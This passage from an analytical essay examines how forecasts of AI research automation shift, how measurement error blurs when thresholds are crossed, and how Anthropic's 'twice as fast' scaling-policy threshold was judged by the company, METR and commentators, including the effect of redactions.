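Quick corrections to a forecast can also mislead. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would stay below about 40 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written in March, she called her software forecasts much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, though the margin of error on that figure ran from 5 to 66 hours. In November METR measured a horizon of up to 27 hours, close to her original median of 24. METR used newer and harder tasks for that measurement, so the horizon on the old tasks would probably be longer.

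The AI Futures Project has moved its own dates both later and earlier. Between April 2025 and January 2026, one of its forecasters moved a median date for AI that outperforms top experts from 2031 to 2035. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change. The forecasts for 2027 came less than three months later. Before those forecasts, the chance of the acceleration the group now estimates was below 4% even in its most aggressive model.

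Updating a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but a government that recalculated its trigger after each update could have switched between 4% and 62% more than once in a year. It would do better to choose a rule that works across the whole range of p that informed people have recently held, and to revise that rule on a fixed schedule.

### Extending the 26%

The table extends Anthropic's rise from under 1% to 26% into the future in three possible ways, taking February as 1%. The last column uses the earlier illustrative bell curve of automation levels and assumes the average level keeps rising by 0.14 a month.

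| Share that AI leads | Straight line | S-curve | Steady rise in the average level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | February 2027 | October 2026 | October 2026 |
| 90% | November 2027 | January 2027 | March 2027 |
| 99% | January 2028 | May 2027 | July 2027 |

All three methods pass through the same two points. The straight line adds about 4.2 percentage points every month. On the S-curve, the rise from 1% to 26% is the slow early part, so the curve is steeper in the middle. Its k is about 7.1 a year, nearly five times that of the fast world.

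The S-curve is also very sensitive to what "under 1%" means. If the share in February was 0.1%, k is about 11.7 and the 99% date moves from May 2027 to February 2027, while the straight line barely changes. Two readings are not enough to choose between the curves. A third in mid-December 2026 would help a lot, because the straight line gives 43% for that date and the S-curve gives 79%.

METR's model also uses an S-curve, but a much flatter one. The share depends on algorithmic efficiency, which grows fivefold a year, multiplied by computing power, which grows 2.6-fold a year. Across the model's range for how readily those gains turn into automation, k starts between about 0.6 and 1.7 a year. The median date for 99% automation is in 2032. The gap between that k and 7.1 suggests that the two shares measure different things. A jump across one cut-off on Anthropic's scale can happen much faster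 than a rise in the share of work that no longer needs people.

Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated Anthropic's automation levels and got a date of late 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, without allowing for AI speeding up its own progress. Their other simple methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The choice of quantity to extrapolate can matter more than the choice of curve. An exponential extrapolation of the uplift that staff report gave the latest of these dates, while a straight-line extrapolation of an estimate of AI's research judgement gave one of the earliest.

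The shape of the growth curve still matters a great deal over longer periods. METR found that changing one setting in an earlier AI Futures model, whether the growth of time horizons speeds up, could move the date for full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. Every extrapolation also assumes that nobody intervenes. Anthropic expects its own figures to shift if AI companies coordinate a slowdown, so a threshold that triggered one would make the extrapolation wrong.

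### How the definition moves the median

Large surveys of AI researchers may not give a steadier value for p than a few forecasters who revise their dates every quarter, because survey medians depend on the wording of the question. According to *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (2026), the median in expert surveys moves by more than seventy years when the question changes from "all cognitive tasks" to "all occupations fully automatable".

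Some gap is reasonable, because occupations include physical work and cognitive tasks don't. A roofer's estimate of the materials may be automated long before the roofing. But physical work seems unlikely to explain a gap of seventy years. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so AI and robots that could do every task could also do every occupation. People probably think of "tasks" as pieces of work that AI already does in demonstrations, but think of "occupations" as the whole job of a surgeon or teacher, including the parts that nobody writes down.

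The same gap appears within a single forecast. *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* puts AI that can do knowledge work and software engineering between 2031 and 2034, but AI that transforms the economy on the scale of an economic revolution between 2038 and 2048.

This can change a threshold without anyone noticing. Suppose the share is 1% today and an official uses a survey's median to calculate k, counting 99% as full automation. If the median is 20 years away, k is 0.46, and a three-year response has to start when the share is 50% to be ready before it reaches 80%. If the official instead uses the median from the question about occupations, and it is 90 years away, k is 0.10 and the trigger moves to 75%. If the 20-year answer is right, a response started at 75% would be ready about two years and four months late.

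## Judging whether a threshold has been crossed

Once a government or company has chosen a threshold, someone has to judge when the share of tasks automated has passed it. The measurements are imperfect, and any error in the measured share leads to an error in the estimated date of crossing.

### From an error in the share to an error in the date

To convert one into the other, divide the error by how fast the share is rising. If a survey could be wrong by 2 percentage points and the share rises by 4 points a year, the date could be wrong by half a year. On the S-curve, the share rises at k·s(1 − s) a year, so an error of ε in the share shifts the date by about

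$$\Delta t \approx \frac{\varepsilon}{k\,s(1-s)}$$

At a 5% share in the slow world, the share rises by 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 1.4 points a year. An error of 2 points in the measured share therefore moves the estimated crossing date by about 17 months either way.

| Threshold | Error in the date, slow world | Error in the date, fast world |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17 months | 3 to 4 months |
| 20% | 5 months | 1 month |
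| 50% | 3 months | 3 weeks |

The formula treats a short piece of the curve as a straight line, which is slightly inaccurate at low shares. If a survey in the slow world shows 5%, the announcement comes 21 months too early when the true share is 3% and 14 months too late when it is 7%.

The same division works for other measures. Time horizons grow by doubling, so their error has to be measured in doublings too. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the date when a model passes a 40-hour horizon could be wrong by more than four months either way. ErnestScribbler also found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would move the date one to two months earlier.

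Errors like these can stay the same from one reading to the next. When they do, they barely affect the measured pace of progress, but they shift the estimated date of every threshold crossing, and taking more readings doesn't correct them. So two forecasters can agree on how fast AI is improving and still disagree about whether it has passed a threshold.

### Writing the rule before the readings arrive

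Someone who chooses a definition after seeing the data can usually find one that gives the answer they want. It is much harder to do this with a rule that was public a year earlier. A hypothetical labour ministry that wants to know when AI leads 20% of office work might publish this one:

| What to settle in advance | The ministry's choice |
|---|---|
| Definition | The share of office work, by hours, in which AI does most of the task and a person supervises |
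| Data | 400 pieces of work a month, drawn at random in proportion to hours and graded by people |
| Baseline | The task list and the measured share in January 2027 |
| Interval | A 95% interval published with every reading |
| Probability | More likely than not that the share has passed 20% |
| Persistence | Two readings in a row |
| Other evidence | A survey of how office workers spend their time |
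| Who decides | The national statistics office, within 30 days |

The rule also has to cover missing or unclear data. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as negative. In a small survey, one answer can change the result. The ministry should decide in advance what to do with work that its graders can't classify.

A baseline is especially important when the threshold is an effect, such as a doubling of speed, because the baseline may be impossible to measure later. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR ran into this problem. Its experiment, begun in August 2025, required developers to do some tasks without AI. More and more developers refused to take part for that reason, which probably made the measured speed-up too small. METR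 had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. If METR had waited another year to start, even fewer people might have agreed to work without AI.

People who stand to gain or lose from the answer should not decide whether a threshold has been crossed. A company that announces a crossing may have to delay a product, and a ministry that announces one may get a bigger budget. Outside reviewers have interests too. METR took no payment for its review of AI acceleration at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company, and that it might lose access to companies in future because it had criticized redactions.

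### How sure is sure enough

A sample of 400 gives the ministry a standard error of 2 percentage points when the share is near 20%. If a reading comes out at 22%, the chance that the true share is above 20% is about 84%, assuming the ministry had no strong expectation beforehand. Whether 84% is enough depends on which mistake costs more. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of missing a real crossing. Announcing is better when the probability of a crossing is above

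$$p^* = \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a missed crossing is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the ministry should announce that the threshold has been crossed once the probability of a crossing reaches 5%. It should wait for 95% if a false alarm is 19 times as harmful as a missed crossing.

| Required probability | Reading needed | Timing in the slow world | Timing in the fast world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16.7% | 9 months early | 8 weeks early |
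| 50% | 20% | On time | On time |
| 95% | 23.3% | 8 months late | 7 weeks late |

These timings assume that the readings happen to be accurate. In the slow world, the top and bottom rows differ by almost a year and a half, even though they use the same survey and threshold. An official who announces only "statistically significant" results has therefore chosen to announce the crossing late, perhaps without realizing it. Statistical significance may be the right standard for a law that would close offices, but it is a poor one for an early warning.

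### False alarms and late calls

Readings vary by chance, so measuring more often makes a false alarm more likely. If the true share stays at 17%, each monthly reading has about a 7% chance of coming out at 20% or more, and the chance of at least one false alarm over a year is 56%. Requiring two such readings in a row cuts that to 5%.

| Readings of 20% or more required | False alarm within a year at a true share of 17% | Typical call, slow world | Typical call, fast world |
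|---|---|---|---|
| One | 56% | 4 months early | On time |
| Two in a row | 5% | 1 month late | 2 months late |
| Three in a row | 0.3% | 4 months late | 3 months late |

In the slow world, the share stays just below 20% for so long that measurement error usually produces a reading above the threshold before the share actually crosses it. Requiring two such readings in a row nearly offsets this, so the ministry's choice suits gradual growth. In the fast world, the same requirement delays detection by two months, which could matter if the response takes only six.

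Requiring a result to persist helps only with errors that change from month to month. If the graders are always 3 points too generous, the second reading will be as wrong as the first. It is also the wrong requirement for a cheap, reversible response, such as drafting a plan, which a ministry can begin after one high reading and stop if the next one is low.

Using several indicators helps with errors that persist, as long as the indicators don't share them. Suppose two indicators each have a 10% chance of a false alarm and a 70% chance of detecting a real crossing, and their errors are independent:

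| Rule | False alarm | Detects a real crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Either indicator is enough | 19% | 91% |
| Both must agree | 1% | 49% |

Two indicators graded by the same AI model could easily be wrong together, in which case requiring both adds very little.

Each indicator also needs its own cut-off. Anthropic considers its eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, though still a sign of acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the twelvefold uplift reported by Anthropic's staff came from informal Slack polls using emoji reactions, and that METR treated it as very loose evidence. Either figure would have satisfied a rule that called a doubling whenever any indicator passed 2, although neither measures how fast the company's models improve.

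### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Anthropic has already had to make this kind of judgment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which concerns an effect of automation rather than a share of tasks. According to Cotra's summary, the threshold is crossed when progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the speedup is plausibly due to AI rather than other inputs.

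Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automation of AI R&D among the policy changes since the previous report. In the same report, the company judged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff then spent eleven weeks at the company, from August 12 to October 29, reviewing internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. On November 5, METR published a review of the August report and a separate assessment of the pace in October. In the review, METR found it "plausible" that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the early warning threshold. In the assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was roughly double the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. Brinsa reports that the team was not unanimous.

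In the same week, Anthropic stated in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 6, Cotra wrote that, from her reading of METR's assessment and the policy, Anthropic appeared to have already crossed it.

So within three months there were four answers: not yet, plausibly, soon and already. They conflict less than they seem to, partly because the August statement and METR's review were about the summer, while Cotra was writing about the autumn. "Plausible" is also a weaker claim than "more likely than not", and a filing follows a different standard because a company selling shares has a legal reason to mention a serious risk early. Some disagreement remains even after allowing for these differences.

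### A difference of 1.5 index points

METR's public estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny gives the main figures:

| METR's estimate | New pace compared with the old |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Across alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
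| With all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

If the 95% interval is read as a probability distribution around 1.9, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. That would meet a rule requiring a one-in-four chance, but not one requiring "more likely than not". Cotra's summary of the policy doesn't give a required probability, so the benchmark data alone can't show who is right.

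The interval is also too narrow because, according to Brinsa, it covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Collecting more scores for the same models would not remove that uncertainty.

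The disputed difference between 1.9 times the old pace and 2 times is only about 1.5 index points a year. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the old pace, the old pace was about 15 points a year and a doubling would need 30.5. Two of the unreleased models on METR's chart differ by slightly more than 1.5 points from public models with the same dates, and dprkay suspects that each pair is two versions of one model.

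Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, scored much higher than the models before it, and an analyst can treat that gain as part of a steeper trend or as a single jump. dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and a steeper line afterwards, and got 1.63 times the old pace, or 1.69 when the steeper line started ten weeks later. The choice affects whether a threshold has been crossed. Suppose the index rises by 29 points in a year. It could have risen steadily at 1.9 times the old pace, or jumped by 6 points and otherwise grown at 1.5 times the old pace. Only the steady rise would be close to a sustained doubling.

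METR's assessment is evidence that the change was more than a jump, because newer unreleased models kept to the faster trend. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old pace, but says the whole pattern could also be noise.

The error-to-date rule gives a rough estimate of how precisely anyone could date the crossing. If the ratio rose steadily from 1.5 to 2 over six months, an error of 0.4 (the distance from 1.9 down to the bottom of METR's interval) would move the date by almost five months. That is longer than the roughly three months between Anthropic's "not yet" in August and Cotra's "already" in November.

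### Twice as fast as what?

METR compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Cotra's summary, the policy instead refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The two baselines would be the same only if progress had been steady. If Anthropic's fastest sustained rate had been 20% above the average for the period, METR's ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6 under the policy. METR lists an unusually slow historical rate as a reason it might have overestimated the acceleration.

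Including models from every developer lowers the ratio to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The policy is about Anthropic's own progress, so the Anthropic-only figure fits it better. But a baseline from one company's models has few data points, so one slow year can make the next look like a dramatic speedup.

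Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, in its August judgement, Anthropic did not yet believe its research was going twice as fast as it would without AI. This is a different baseline from the speed of past research, because things other than AI may also have sped up the work.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On the 1.9 estimate, progress is 90% faster than the old pace, and AI would account for 72 of those 90 percentage points. Without AI, progress would now run at 1.18 times the old pace, so AI makes it about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. For AI to double the pace by this comparison, progress would have to run at nearly 2.7 times the old pace. If AI caused only half of the acceleration, this comparison would never show a doubling, however fast progress became.

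Cotra's summary suggests that the baseline is the historical one and that AI's role is a separate condition. METR's central estimate is at or very near the threshold on that reading, but well below it on the other. Anthropic could remove this ambiguity by publishing the baseline rate in index points per year and the dates it covers.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

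Hiring and growth in computing power for experiments are both "other inputs" in the policy's sense. The growth in computing power led Tadepalli to put AI's share below half. Davidson accepts a roughly twofold speed-up but thinks part of it came from AI progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. That cause is harder to classify because it is neither AI doing the research nor an increase in anything the company puts into the research.

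nostalgebraist's alternative, that Anthropic in late 2025 got the boost from reasoning training that OpenAI had got in 2024, raises a similar problem. He or she points out that the best models across the industry didn't speed up twice and end up at four times the original pace. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor. If that explanation is right, Anthropic's old rate was low partly because the company had not yet made an improvement that a rival already had. The later doubling would then satisfy the policy's condition on speed without being much evidence that AI had automated research.

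The condition on cause is fairly easy to meet, since AI's role need only be plausible. Even Tadepalli's estimate attributes a substantial part of the acceleration to AI. Critics of METR's 80% therefore refute Cotra's reading only if the policy requires AI to have caused the whole doubling, and the phrase in Cotra's summary, "plausibly attributable", is ambiguous about that.

### What Anthropic withheld

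Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. According to Bot Mutiny, the company removed evidence that included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra notes that the redactions also include METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. dprkay quotes an Anthropic researcher in the assessment whose "favored interpretation" of the acceleration is a factor other than AI, but the name of that factor is redacted too.

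Outsiders also depend on Anthropic for the scores of unreleased models. Mowshowitz writes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that there was a step up at Mythos and no other change in pace. He thinks the internal models rule that out, and says they raised the estimate to 1.9, from roughly 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. Anyone relying on released models would therefore tend to recognize that a threshold had been crossed later than the company could.

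Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them for the same reason, calling the details commercially sensitive. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The argument for the redactions has some force, because if acceleration is dangerous, giving every company a method that doubles one company's pace would add to the danger. Anthropic also let METR see far more than it had to, and METR could share its main conclusions freely and state where they depended on redacted evidence.

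Secrecy is a weaker defence of the August wording, because publishing Anthropic's central estimate with its uncertainty would not have taught a competitor how to speed up research. Brinsa writes that the estimate in the private version of the report was just below 2, and that the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic did think its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so "not yet" was an honest best guess.

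Outsiders learned of METR's doubts about the July 15 models nearly four months after that date. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic would have made about seven months' worth of progress in the meantime.

Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the assessment. He also backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. As a narrower remedy, the company could agree in advance that an outside reviewer may always publish the ratio, its interval, the estimated share due to AI and a verdict on each condition of the policy. The technical details could stay secret. However, METR warns that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about it. Full access would let more people check the judgment, but they might still disagree.
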